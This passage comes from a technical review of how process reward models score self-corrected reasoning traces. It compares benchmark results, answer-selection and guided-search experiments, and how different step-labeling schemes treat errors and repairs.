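He and colleagues prefer the main cutoff and argue that the other one makes PRMs look better than they are by forcing them to flag a fixed proportion of sections. The lowest-5% figures are also puzzling. The smaller Qwen scorer has a recall of 74% and a precision of 40%, but 5% of all the sections in DeltaBench is fewer than one section per trace, which is too few to find three-quarters of the errors at that precision. The researchers probably took the 5% over some unit smaller than the section. The check on the lowest-scoring section is the safest of the three measures, and it shows the best PRM finding an error about half the time. That PRM's three lowest-scoring sections contain 69% of the errors they could contain, and its five lowest contain 83%.

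The Qwen scorers were trained on mathematics, yet the smaller one scored about as well on physics, chemistry and biology (31.1) and on general reasoning (34.2) as on mathematics (29.6). Only its programming score was noticeably lower, at 23.8. Unfamiliar subject matter is therefore a poor explanation for its low scores.

General language models also judged the same traces, acting as critics. A critic reads the whole trace and flags every section it judges wrong, so it needs no cutoff and can take into account whether a later section corrected an earlier one. GPT-4-turbo did best, with an F1 of 40.8. It found 57% of the wrong sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were wrong. GPT-4o scored 30.9, DeepSeek-R1 28.4, o1-preview 27.0 and o1-mini 19.9. The small Qwen PRM scored 29.2, between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

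Reasoning models were no better as critics here. DeepSeek-R1 also scored 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models. When He and colleagues examined the failures, they found that o1-preview tended to assume a trace was correct without checking it thoroughly, and that small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 often answered the question instead of following the instructions. These critics date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are much better.

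### One name, several scores

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gets an F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench, according to Tan, Yao and colleagues (2025) in *AURORA*, and 29.2 on DeltaBench. The difference doesn't measure how much accuracy the model loses on self-corrected traces, because the two benchmarks calculate F1 differently.

The ProcessBench score averages accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions. The DeltaBench score combines precision and recall on the wrong sections of each trace. Yang and colleagues also use precision and recall, but on the correct steps. To show how these metrics differ, here is what four hypothetical scorers would get on just the six-step example, where steps 3 and 4 are wrong and step 5 corrects them.

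| Steps the scorer flags as wrong | ProcessBench | Yang and colleagues | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No credit | 0.80 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | Full credit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3, 4, 5 and 6 | Full credit | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 only | No credit | 0.67 | 0 |

A scorer that flags nothing gets 0.80 under one formula and zero under another. The scorer in the last row misses both errors and flags only the repair, yet Yang and colleagues' formula gives it the same score as a scorer that catches both errors and then flags everything after them.

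DeltaBench also differs from ProcessBench in that it scores sections instead of steps, and more than half of its traces are not on mathematics. Nearly all of its traces contain errors, while many ProcessBench solutions have none.

Measuring the loss requires scoring traces with and without self-correction by the same formula. Tan and colleagues make this possible with UniversalBench, which they built because ProcessBench has few long outputs and its labels stop at the first error. Seven models wrote the solutions, a language model divided them into steps by meaning, and people selected a balanced set. The researchers score every step by weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for correct and wrong steps in proportion to how common each kind is.

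UniversalBench has Olympiad problems in two forms, with short direct answers and with long reflective ones, which makes for the fairest comparison:

- The Qwen scorer fell from 73.7 on the short answers to 60.2 on the long ones.
- A Qwen model fine-tuned on PRM800K fell from 74.0 to 54.9.
- Skywork's 7-billion-parameter scorer fell from 61.7 to 16.5.
- The Llama scorer trained on Mistral's solutions fell from 45.0 to 11.3.
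- Math-Shepherd's scorer rose, from 24.3 to 49.3.

The Qwen scorer drops about 14 points, close to its 10-point loss in the direct test, and Skywork again drops much more. Math-Shepherd's score oddly rises. This may be because the long answers contain a larger share of wrong steps, which raises weighted F1 for a scorer that marks many steps wrong, but Tan and colleagues do not give the proportion of wrong steps in each group. Their comparison also cannot separate the effect of repairs from that of length, since the long answers have both.

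### Text from newer models

The tests described so far used models from 2024 and early 2025. The best evidence on text from stronger models comes from *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which collected solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent Olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions.

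One of the benchmark's tasks is to find the first error. It is scored with the same formula as ProcessBench, so scores on this task can be compared with ProcessBench scores. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 here. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 32.5, and Skywork's model scored 8.4. Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers fail mostly because they mark nearly every step as correct, the same leniency that the Qwen scorer showed on PRMBench.

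These solutions, however, are polished proofs rather than reasoning traces. The prompt asked for an exam-style proof written in steps, and the solutions leave out the models' private reasoning. The 72-billion-parameter scorer still lost about 41 points on them. Harder mathematics and subtler errors can halve a PRM's score even without backtracking, so I would not attribute the low DeltaBench scores to self-correction alone.

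Hard2Verify also shows that critics have improved. GPT-5 scored 69.7 on finding the first error, and the open model gpt-oss-120B scored 60.6. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as critics on the same benchmark, whose solutions date from 2025, and each of them beat gpt-oss-120B.

In the most recent work on the question, *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue that a PRM that cannot see later steps mistakes a useful detour for the first error. Without the later steps, their scorer located the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases, misplaced it in 37.6%, and missed it in 13.2%. With the later steps, the share of misplaced errors fell to 15.7%, an improvement they attribute mostly to the scorer no longer penalizing detours. These figures are consistent with the idea that standard PRMs penalize backtracking. But they do not separate detours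 from other misplaced errors, and their main benchmarks, ProcessBench and PRMBench, contain short solutions from older models.

No published test appears to have run a standard PRM on the full traces of a reasoning model released in 2026. The losses were measured on traces from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from the first generation of reasoning models. A newer model may correct its errors more cleanly, which should make its traces easier to judge, or it may make subtler errors that a lenient PRM would accept.

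## Do these scores still help to choose or guide a reasoning model's answers?

A scorer that misjudges many steps can still be useful, because choosing among finished solutions only requires it to rank a correct one first. The baseline is majority voting, which picks the most common answer among the samples and needs no scorer. On short solutions, PRMs beat voting by a small margin. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found a lead of 3.1 percentage points for the largest PRM they tested. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, found a lead of 1.3 points (72.7% against 71.4%) over 23 sets of problems. Both tests used Qwen mathematics models that don't write long self-checking traces.

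### Choosing among finished traces

In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the same comparison on two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They sampled 8, 16, 32 or 64 solutions to each of the 30 questions on the 2024 AIME, the 30 on the 2025 AIME and the 18 on a 2024 Chinese olympiad. They then used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B to choose the solution whose lowest step score was highest.

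They conclude that existing PRMs do little or nothing for these models and often do worse than voting. Their data support the first claim better than the second. Across two models, three contests and four sample sizes, voting and the PRM tied exactly in 17 of 24 comparisons. Voting won five and the PRM won two, each time by about one question. With 64 samples, the two methods tied on every contest. The 64-sample results, given as questions answered correctly out of 78, are as follows.

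| How the answer was chosen | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| A single sample | 56 | 57 |
| Majority vote | 64 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 64 | 64 |
| The model's own grading | 66 | 66 |
| At least one of the 64 was right | 73 | 72 |

Choosing a solution by the PRM's scores gets seven or eight more questions right than picking one at random, so the scores carry information about reasoning models. Voting does equally well without a PRM, and both methods miss eight or nine questions that at least one sample got right.

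Two of the published figures look like mistakes. One PRM result on the Chinese olympiad is 76.7%, which no whole number of questions out of 18 can produce. On the 2025 AIME, QwQ's vote among eight samples scored 76.7%, higher than the 73.3% of questions on which at least one of the eight was right. These discrepancies are as large as the gaps between the methods, which is another reason not to treat five wins against two as evidence of harm.

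The minimum rule also makes the result hard to interpret, because a PRM that ties with voting under it may be giving correct answers low scores for errors it identified correctly.

Voting had a small lead in a larger test. In *TrajSelector*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled Qwen3-8B's solutions to 260 questions from six mathematics contests, with the model's long reasoning switched on. The table shows how many questions each method got right.

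| Solutions sampled per question | 5 | 10 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 100 | 107 | 104 | 104 |
| Math-Shepherd | 103 | 106 | 107 | 105 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 106 | 112 | 113 | 119 |
| Majority vote | 111 | 108 | 122 | 124 |
| At least one was right | 131 | 148 | 161 | 168 |

The Qwen scorer beats random choice at every sample size but beats voting only with ten samples. Math-Shepherd's scorer, the harshest on self-corrected solutions in the direct test by Yang and colleagues, does about as well as random choice.

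The setup may have favored voting. Yu and colleagues stopped each solution at 10,000 tokens, and long traces on AIME problems often run past that. An unfinished trace has no answer, so it isn't counted in the vote, but a PRM can still give it the highest score. This could explain some of the PRM's deficit.

It is possible to select better answers from the same samples. Yu and colleagues' own scorer got 137 questions right with 32 samples. The scorer is a small network that takes Qwen3-8B's internal activations as input, and it was trained on about 134,000 of that model's traces.

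Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report the best result for a standard PRM in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. They sampled between 8 and 128 solutions to each of 500 competition problems and ranked them by the last step's score. Ranking with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 51.6% for a single sample to 61.0%, averaged over the sample sizes, and that of Qwen3-8B from 79.2% to 82.4%.

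These gains were not compared with majority voting, which might have matched them. The starting figure of 51.6% is also very low for a reasoning model on these problems. Many of its traces probably reached the length limit before finishing. If so, a scorer could raise the figure a lot just by ranking finished traces higher.

The same experiment has the clearest case of a PRM making results worse. On the distilled model, selecting answers with a scorer trained only on PRM800K's human step labels gave 46.0%, against 51.6% with no selection. The scorer helped the other five models, raising Llama 3 70B from 43.6% to 57.2% but Qwen3-8B only slightly. The one bad result out of six could have several causes, but it came from the model distilled from a reasoning model's traces.

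### A model that grades itself

Feng, Chen and colleagues also had QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 grade their own solutions, a method they call Self-PRM. It beat voting in 13 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other 11. The gains were small, usually one question and never more than two. With 64 samples, they came to two questions out of 78 for each model.

Self-grading was much less reliable on hard problems. On one olympiad question, QwQ accepted 55 of its 64 solutions as correct, but only 2 of those 55 were. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 39 of its solutions to the same question, and 10 of those were correct.

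Precision is bound to be low when almost every solution is wrong, so it helps to compare it with the share of all solutions that were right. On the 12 hard problems that Feng, Chen and colleagues list for QwQ, 18 of its 768 solutions were right (2.3%), as were 6 of the 174 it accepted (3.4%). For DeepSeek-R1, on 14 problems, 107 of 896 solutions were right (11.9%), as were 37 of the 202 it accepted (18.3%). Each model accepted about a third of its right solutions and a little over a fifth of its wrong ones.

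That is only slightly better than chance. A reasoning model may well be a poor judge of the errors it failed to repair, because whatever led it to miss a mistake while writing can lead it to miss it again while grading.

### Guiding a solution as it is written

Guided search depends on the scores more than selection does, because it uses them at every step rather than once at the end. In *Reasoning Is Not a Race*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that, on long traces, beam search with a PRM does not consistently beat methods that use no PRM.

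Their explanation is that, as a trace gets longer, the expected quality of its steps either rises to a peak and then falls, or declines from the start. They therefore stop the search at the peak, which they detect from z-scores of nearby PRM rewards. A z-score is how many standard deviations a value is above or below an average, so a run of unusually low ones suggests that the peak has passed. Stopping there beat both ordinary guided search and the unguided methods across several mathematics benchmarks and model sizes.

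The success of early stopping is some evidence that the PRM's rewards are informative on long traces, but it does not show that the later steps are bad. Rewards would also fall late in a trace if the PRM penalized rechecking and retraction themselves. Stopping early would then lose little accuracy, because Kang and colleagues found that second looks add little.

Two other studies of guided search found similar results, but neither used a reasoning model to generate solutions. The 23-set comparison by Cinquin and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, guided by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Choosing the best of eight finished solutions by last score gave the 72.7% mentioned above. Beam search with four partial solutions gave at most 71.9%, and Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a partial solution by completing it and scoring the end, gave 71.2%. Neither search method was significantly worse than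 best-of-eight, but both generated far more text.

Simpler searches that rely on every intermediate score did worse. Always taking the highest-scoring next step gave 71.6% accuracy with 6 candidates per step and 71.2% with 20. Always extending the highest-scoring partial solution, at any depth, gave 46.0%. At least one of the eight plain samples was right 79.8% of the time, so the generator could solve many problems for which the scorer failed to pick out a correct answer. Cinquin and colleagues attribute the failure to the PRM's scores on early steps, which predict the final result less well than its scores near the end.

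Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, explain mathematically why search magnifies a scorer's mistakes. Suppose a PRM's score for a partial solution is its true value plus some bias and a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Call a partial solution viable if some continuation of it reaches the right answer. A search that keeps only the top-scoring candidate goes wrong whenever one non-viable candidate gets a lucky enough error to outscore every viable one. A special case of their theorem puts the probability of this at no less than

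$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n_+}\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Gamma}{\sigma}\right)^{n_-}\right]$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of viable and non-viable candidates, $\Gamma$ is the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one before the random error, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With one candidate of each kind and $\Gamma = \sigma$, the probability is at least 8%. With one viable candidate and seven non-viable ones it is at least 35%. A scorer is therefore least reliable as a guide when the generator is weak and most of its proposals are bad.

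The risk also grows with the number of steps. If each step has at least a 2% chance of losing the last viable candidate, a search will fail at least 18% of the time over 10 steps and at least 70% of the time over 60.

They tested the idea with two small generators, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM. Guided beam search did worse than best-of-N in 9 of 16 settings, better in 5 and equally well in 2. Their method keeps high-scoring partial solutions that differ from one another, so that one local scoring error cannot fill the whole beam with similar solutions. It improved on guided beam search by 0.6 to 4.4 points on 500 competition problems.

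The argument treats the loss of the last viable candidate as irreversible, which fits reasoning models poorly. A model that can write "Wait, let me start again" could still recover from almost any partial solution, so strictly speaking almost every partial solution is viable. This may make little difference in practice, because models seldom recover from a wrong first answer. To describe a self-correcting model properly, the theory would need to replace "viable" with a probability of recovery.

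### Why selection can hide a penalty on repairs

These experiments test whether a PRM improves final accuracy, and a PRM could treat every repair unfairly without changing that accuracy. Suppose it takes 0.3 off the score of every trace in which the model retracts something. If all 64 candidates contain a retraction, the ranking and the accuracy stay the same. Since DeepSeek-R1 typically reconsiders its first attempt at least once, most of its candidates could carry the same penalty. The penalty changes the choice only on questions where the right solutions contain retractions and some of the wrong ones do not.

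Conversely, a PRM might judge every repair correctly and still fail to beat voting, because it cannot tell whether a difficult argument is valid. Hard2Verify found that the Qwen scorers do badly on difficult proofs that contain no backtracking. And when a reasoning model gives the same answer in most of its samples, any selector has little room to improve the result. The ties that Feng, Chen and colleagues report could therefore occur whether a PRM misjudges most repairs or none.

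A more informative test would sort each question's candidate answers into correct solutions with a repaired error, correct solutions without one, and wrong solutions. It would then measure how often the PRM ranks each kind of correct solution above the wrong ones. Neither Feng, Chen and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues report how many of their traces contain a repaired error.

A penalty on repairs is less likely to cancel out in guided search. In the example about numbers divisible by neither 4 nor 6, suppose a search has reached step 4, which wrongly gives 35, and the model proposes two continuations. One identifies the double count, and the other gives 35 as the answer. A PRM that penalizes retractions lowers only the first continuation's score, and the search keeps the wrong answer.

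An experiment by Gan and colleagues comes closest to isolating this effect. Their scorer estimates two probabilities for each step: $\alpha_t$, the chance that the step breaks an argument that was sound, and $\beta_t$, the chance that it repairs one that was not. The probability $p_t$ that the argument is sound after step $t$ is then

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

starting from $p_0 = 1$. In the six-step example, if step 3 has $\alpha = 0.9$, the score falls from 1 to 0.1. If step 5 has $\beta = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0$, the score rises to 0.91.

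They also trained a version with $\beta_t$ fixed at zero, so the score can only fall and never recovers after an error. This lowered the result by 0.8 points in selection, averaged over six generators (from 74.4% to 73.6%), and by 3.3 points in beam search with Qwen3-1.7B (from 72.2% to 68.9%).

The larger loss in guided search fits the idea that a penalty on repairs mostly cancels out in selection. But removing $\beta_t$ also changes the training. Most training solutions are labeled only for their final answer, so a scorer that cannot represent recovery has to treat every step of a solution that ended right as sound, even if one was wrong. Some of the 3.3 points may therefore come from what the scorer learned about ordinary steps.

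## Do the training labels cause the misjudgment?

The design of a standard PRM allows it to give step 3 a low score and step 5 a high one. But it may never learn to, because the usual ways of labeling training data provide few or no examples of a correct step that follows a wrong one.

### Labels that stop at the first error

*First-error labeling* means labeling a solution only as far as its first mistake. It goes back to PRM800K, a set of step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected from human labelers in 2023. The labelers marked steps positive, negative or neutral. For about 95% of the data, they read a finished solution and stopped at the first negative step. For the rest, they chose among several candidates for each next step, and the solution continued only from a candidate they had accepted. Either way, they never labeled a step that came after an error.

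Lightman and colleagues deliberately stopped labeling at the first error to keep the comparison with outcome reward models simple. Both kinds of model learn from a right solution that every step is correct. From a wrong one, the PRM also learns where the first error is, and labels after that point would have increased its advantage. Stopping there also limited the labelers' work, because without an answer key they could only tell whether a solution was right by looking for its first mistake.

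In the example about numbers divisible by neither 4 nor 6, a PRM800K labeler would mark steps 1 and 2 right, mark step 3 wrong and stop. The training loss then has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{3}\big[\log r_1 + \log r_2 + \log(1-r_3)\big]$$

The training loss leaves out the scores for steps 4, 5 and 6, so training neither rewards nor penalizes any score the PRM gives the repair.

If the developer keeps all six steps and labels steps 3 to 6 wrong, the loss includes $-\log(1-r_5)$, which is 2.30 when the repair scores 0.9 and 0.11 when it scores 0.1. This PRM learns to reject repairs, while training on only three steps teaches a PRM nothing about them.

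Yang and colleagues write in one place that developers conventionally use only the steps up to the first error, and in another that developers count all later steps as incorrect. The first description is accurate for the PRMs whose training data is best documented. PRM800K has no labels after the first error. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Qwen scorers, deleted every step after the first one labeled wrong because they considered the validity of later steps irrelevant and feared that keeping them would confuse the model. The practice continues in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), where the label for a solution is just the position of its first wrong step.

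Jia and colleagues provide the clearest case of counting later steps as wrong. They define a text that contains an error as erroneous however it continues. But their training procedure would not enforce this definition on a repaired trace, because it uses only the final answer. When that answer is right, the loss is lowest if the estimated probability of error is zero at every step. Including the six-step trace in the training data would therefore train the PRM to score step 3 as correct. Jia and colleagues exclude repaired traces from their main argument.

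Leaving steps out creates a subtler problem, because the remaining labels fit two rules a PRM might learn, "this step is wrong" and "an error has occurred by this point". The rules give the same answers on steps 1 to 3 and on every solution that ends at its first error, but different answers on steps 5 and 6. The PRM's scores for those two steps therefore depend on the language model it started from and on how training happens to generalize.

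In the step test by Yang and colleagues, the PRM fine-tuned on PRM800K accepted nearly every correct step, so it can't have rejected many repairs unless repairs were a small share of the correct steps. Its main fault was accepting incorrect steps. The labels may have contributed. Lightman and colleagues used "neutral" for steps that are valid but make no progress or are slightly misleading, and Qwen counted neutral steps as correct when it trained its own PRM on PRM800K. Training this way doesn't teach a PRM to mark down a step for hesitation or repetition alone.

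### Labels from sampled continuations

*Rollout labeling* replaces the human labeler with a language model, called the completer. To label step $t$, the completer starts from the first $t$ steps and writes $N$ continuations through to a final answer. A program compares each answer with the key. Let $a_k$ be 1 if continuation $k$ gets the right answer and 0 if it does not. The two usual labels are

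$$y_t^{\text{hard}} = \max_k a_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k$$

The hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds, and the soft label is the share that succeed. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step for Math-Shepherd, and Zhang and colleagues also used eight.

The hard label rests on the idea that nobody can reach the right answer from a wrong step. A model that corrects itself can. Suppose the completer starts from step 3 of the example, with the false count of 25, and each continuation has a 0.2 chance of noticing the double count and reaching 40. The chance that at least one of eight succeeds is

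$$1-(1-0.2)^8 \approx 0.83$$

So 83% of the time, the wrong step gets the label "correct". The result depends heavily on how often the completer repairs its errors.

| Chance that one continuation repairs the error | Chance that the wrong step is labeled correct |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 99.6% |

The 0.2 is illustrative but plausible. Kang and colleagues' figures imply that Qwen3-8B recovered about 19% of its wrong first answers, which would give 81% here. The rate of about 6% from Jiang and colleagues would give 39%. Both rates are for recovery after a complete wrong answer, and a model may more easily fix a slip it has just made.

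In 2023, Wang and colleagues found that their training labels were 86% accurate with four continuations per step but less accurate with more, because the extra continuations caused more wrong steps to be labeled correct.

Binary search can label a correct step as the first error. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) looks for the first error by testing the middle of a solution, then halving whichever part must contain the error. For a 16-step solution, this takes about 4 tests instead of 16. Suppose a solution stops at step 4 with the answer 35. Continuations from step 2 reach the correct answer, 40, so the error must come later. If one of the eight continuations from step 3 repairs the count, the search treats step 3 as correct too and labels step 4 as the first error, although step 4 is a correct subtraction.

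Rollout labels thus err in the opposite direction from labels that mark everything after an error as wrong. If the completer often repairs its errors, all six steps of the example would probably be labeled "correct". A PRM trained on such labels should tolerate errors, and nothing in the labels would train it to reject steps 5 and 6.

If the completer almost never repairs errors, nearly every continuation after an error fails, so every later step is labeled "wrong". Wang and colleagues compute their loss over all the steps of a solution, so the PRM is trained on these labels. If the completers of 2023 seldom repaired errors, Math-Shepherd's data would have taught a PRM to judge every step after an error as wrong.

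That would fit the harshness of Math-Shepherd's scorer, but not the leniency of the PRM that Yang and colleagues tuned on the same data. Zhang and colleagues found the same difference on short solutions. On the two Olympiad-level sets in ProcessBench, Math-Shepherd's scorer passed 71% and 73% of the flawless solutions and found the first error in about 15% of the flawed ones. A Qwen model trained on the same data passed about 94% and 95% of the flawless solutions and found the first error in 7% and 4% of the flawed ones. The same labels can therefore produce one harsh PRM and one lenient one, which limits how much of the harshness the labels can explain.

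### How noisy are rollout labels?

Requiring two successful continuations out of eight for a "correct" label, rather than one, would reduce how often a wrong step with a 0.2 repair rate gets that label from 83% to about 50%. But when Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from one-eighth to seven-eighths on 3 million samples, results worsened steadily as the threshold rose, both in choosing answers and in finding errors. They recommend labeling a step wrong only if all eight continuations fail.

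A stricter threshold also rejects correct steps on hard problems. Suppose a step is valid, but the problem is so difficult that the completer finishes it correctly only 20% of the time. The number of correct continuations out of eight then has the same distribution as for a wrong step that the completer repairs 20% of the time, so no threshold can separate the two.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi et al., 2025) measured both kinds of mistake by labeling ProcessBench solutions with rollouts from four small Llama and Qwen models and comparing the results with the human labels. Rollouts placed the first error too early mostly on questions the completer usually gets wrong. The more capable Qwen model placed it too late mostly on questions it usually gets right, where it can repair an error and carry on. A better completer therefore places the first error too early less often but is still prone to placing it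 too late. A reasoning model should be especially prone to this because it repairs more errors.

To fix this, they divide the success rate by how often the completer solves the problem from scratch, capping the result at 1. If the completer solves a hard problem 20% of the time, a step from which two of eight continuations succeed gets a label of 1. On an easy problem that it solves 90% of the time, a step with the same two successes gets about 0.28. A threshold on the success rate would give both steps the same label. Ding and colleagues apply the division only near the first predicted error. Together with other changes to the data and training, it raised ProcessBench F1 from 19.9 to 59.1.

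But SCAN looks only for the first error, so it provides no labels for steps like 5 and 6. It also uses right-answer solutions to questions the model usually solves as positive examples, without checking their steps. A self-corrected solution among them would have its error labeled correct.

Zhang and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison of label sources, on short solutions. They started each PRM from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. ProcessBench F1 was 40.1 with 860,000 samples labeled by rollout, 46.5 when a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model labeled the same samples by judging each step directly, and 56.5 with only 264,000 human-labeled samples from PRM800K. The order reversed when the PRMs chose among eight answers, with 65.9% for rollout labels, 65.3% for the language-model judge and 64.9% for human labels. Those differences are small, but they suggest that labels should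 not be judged by answer selection alone.

Rollout labels do the most harm on solutions that contain an error but still reach the correct answer. ProcessBench has 521 of these across its four problem sets. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels found the first error in about 19 of them, and the PRM trained on PRM800K found it in about 174. Some of these errors may have canceled out rather than been corrected, but rollout labels fail in both cases because they depend only on the final answer.

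For the released Qwen scorers, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if rollouts and the language-model judge agreed on where the first error was. In an earlier trial on the 860,000 samples, this filter kept about 40% of the data, and the resulting PRM found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter removes many wrong steps that rollouts had labeled correct, but it still provides no labels for repairs.

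### Discounting the successes that came from a repair

A direct fix is to check how each successful continuation got its answer. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a language model the problem, the earlier steps, the step in question and one continuation that reached the right answer, and ask whether the continuation had to correct a flaw in that step. If it did, they stop counting that success as evidence for the step and compute the hard label from the remaining evidence.

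If only two of step 3's eight continuations reach 40, both by retracting the 25, the judge discards both successes and step 3 gets the label "wrong". This judge needs less skill than one that sees only the solution, because the continuation already contains the correction. Xie and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge.

The correct label for step 4 is less clear. Under the prompt, the judge should mark a step wrong if the continuation fixed a flaw that began in that step, and right if the step is sound given the earlier ones. The subtraction 60 − 25 = 35 is sound given step 3, so the judge could fairly mark it right. People have long disagreed about whether valid algebra on a false value counts as correct, and the method leaves that decision to the judge.

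The correction brought rollout labels closer to PRM800K's human labels for all seven completers. Accuracy rose from 61.0–66.5% to 66.7–69.3%, and F1 rose by 3.3 to 16.4 points, but about three in ten labels were still wrong.

To correct the remaining label errors, Xie and colleagues used the PRM's own scores. After a first round of training, they replaced any label that differed from the PRM's score by more than 0.3 with that score, then retrained. They repeated this twice, with cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.1. The idea is that after the first cleanup, a large disagreement is more likely to come from a wrong label than from an error in the PRM's score.

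The table compares three versions of a 7-billion-parameter PRM, all trained on the same 128,000 solutions. The last column gives the accuracy when each PRM chooses among eight solutions generated by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over four sets of problems.

| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rollouts | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| Rollouts with repairs discounted | 44.3 | 74.7% |
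| The same, with three rounds of revision | 57.4 | 75.9% |

On its own, discounting repairs added 14 points of F1, so lucky repairs were corrupting many labels even with a completer that was not a reasoning model. One solution, for example, calls 481 (13 × 37) a prime number. The PRM trained on plain rollouts gave that step 88.9 out of 100, and the PRM trained on the discounted labels gave it 42.6. The gains are less impressive for answer selection, where the final PRM only matched the 75.8% from majority voting among the same eight solutions.

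Xie and colleagues trained and tested on solutions from ordinary Qwen2.5 models, which contain few self-corrections. Their method teaches a PRM to recognize step 3 as wrong, but their results don't show whether it would also accept step 5, and judging a self-corrected trace requires both.

### Labels that follow the repair

Yang and colleagues labeled every step of their training traces, including those after an error, by the two rules from their step test. Their *error propagation* rule marks a step wrong if it builds on an earlier error, and their *error cessation* rule marks a step right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach.

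Here are the labels each method would give the six steps, assuming the rollout completer repairs an error 20% of the time.

| Step | First error, rest left out | Rest marked wrong | Rollouts | Propagation and cessation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There are 15 multiples of 4 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 2. There are 10 multiples of 6 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 3. So 25 are divisible by at least one | Wrong | Wrong | Usually right | Wrong |
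| 4. That leaves 60 − 25 = 35 | No label | Wrong | Usually right | Wrong |
| 5. The figure should be 20, not 25 | No label | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 6. The answer is 60 − 20 = 40 | No label | Wrong | Right | Right |

Only the last column marks both the error as wrong and the repair as right. The rules also give no credit for merely announcing a check. In the trace about the five runners, steps 7, 8 and 9 all open with "Wait", but only step 9, which finds the mistake, counts as right.

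The rules Yang and colleagues state in the paper do not cover a correct step that follows an error without building on it, correcting it, or trying a new approach. For example, after step 4 the model might have written, "Let me recount the multiples of 4: there are 15." Under the stricter prompt they gave the language model, any step after an error gets a 0 unless it contains a correction or a new idea. Some correct steps in long traces may therefore be labeled "wrong".

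The language model that applied the rules also saw the correct final answer and was prompted to mark the last step right if the answer matched and wrong if it didn't. Yang and colleagues' examples of the training data have labels from OpenAI's o1, by far the most accurate of the three labelers their human checkers graded. With GPT-4o as the labeler, about a third of the labels would have been bad.

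The problems came from a standard competition mathematics dataset and from AIME exams from 1983 to 2023. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned on about 2,000 long traces, generated the solutions. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on the resulting 1.7 million labeled samples.

This PRM chose a correct solution from 64 samples on 81.6% of the 500 competition problems (MATH500). The best of five other PRMs did so on 77.8%, or 19 fewer problems. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, it got 8 right, the same as Math-Shepherd's PRM. When the PRMs instead picked the best of eight candidates for each step as the solution was written, this PRM got 75.0% of the competition problems right, against 74.0% for Skywork's. It had no advantage on grade-school problems, but it got 51.0% of 675 Olympiad-level problems right, against 45.8% for the next best.

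Its step judgments improved more. It accepted 80.6% of the correct steps, and 85.0% of the steps it accepted were correct. It is therefore stricter than the Qwen scorer. The comparison favors it somewhat because the test used the same rules, labeling model and solution writer as its training data.

Another test reduces that worry, because it used solutions from a model whose writing the new PRM had not been trained on. Yang and colleagues sampled solutions to the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME from a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and assembled ten candidates per problem, at most two of them right. They also split the text by two simple rules, first at words that signal reflection and then at blank lines. The new PRM chose a right solution for 16 problems with the first rule and 15 with the second, compared with 11 and 10 for the Qwen scorer and 8 or 9 for each of the other two PRMs.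 Thirty problems is a small sample.

Yang and colleagues also compared their labels with rollout labels on about 1 million steps from the same solutions. Running eight continuations per step took about 23,040 A100 GPU hours. The PRM trained on rollout labels chose a correct solution from 64 samples on 76.0% of the competition problems, and the PRM trained on the new labels did so on 78.6%. The gap was wider with solutions from a Llama model, at 43.6% for rollout labels and 51.8% for the new ones.

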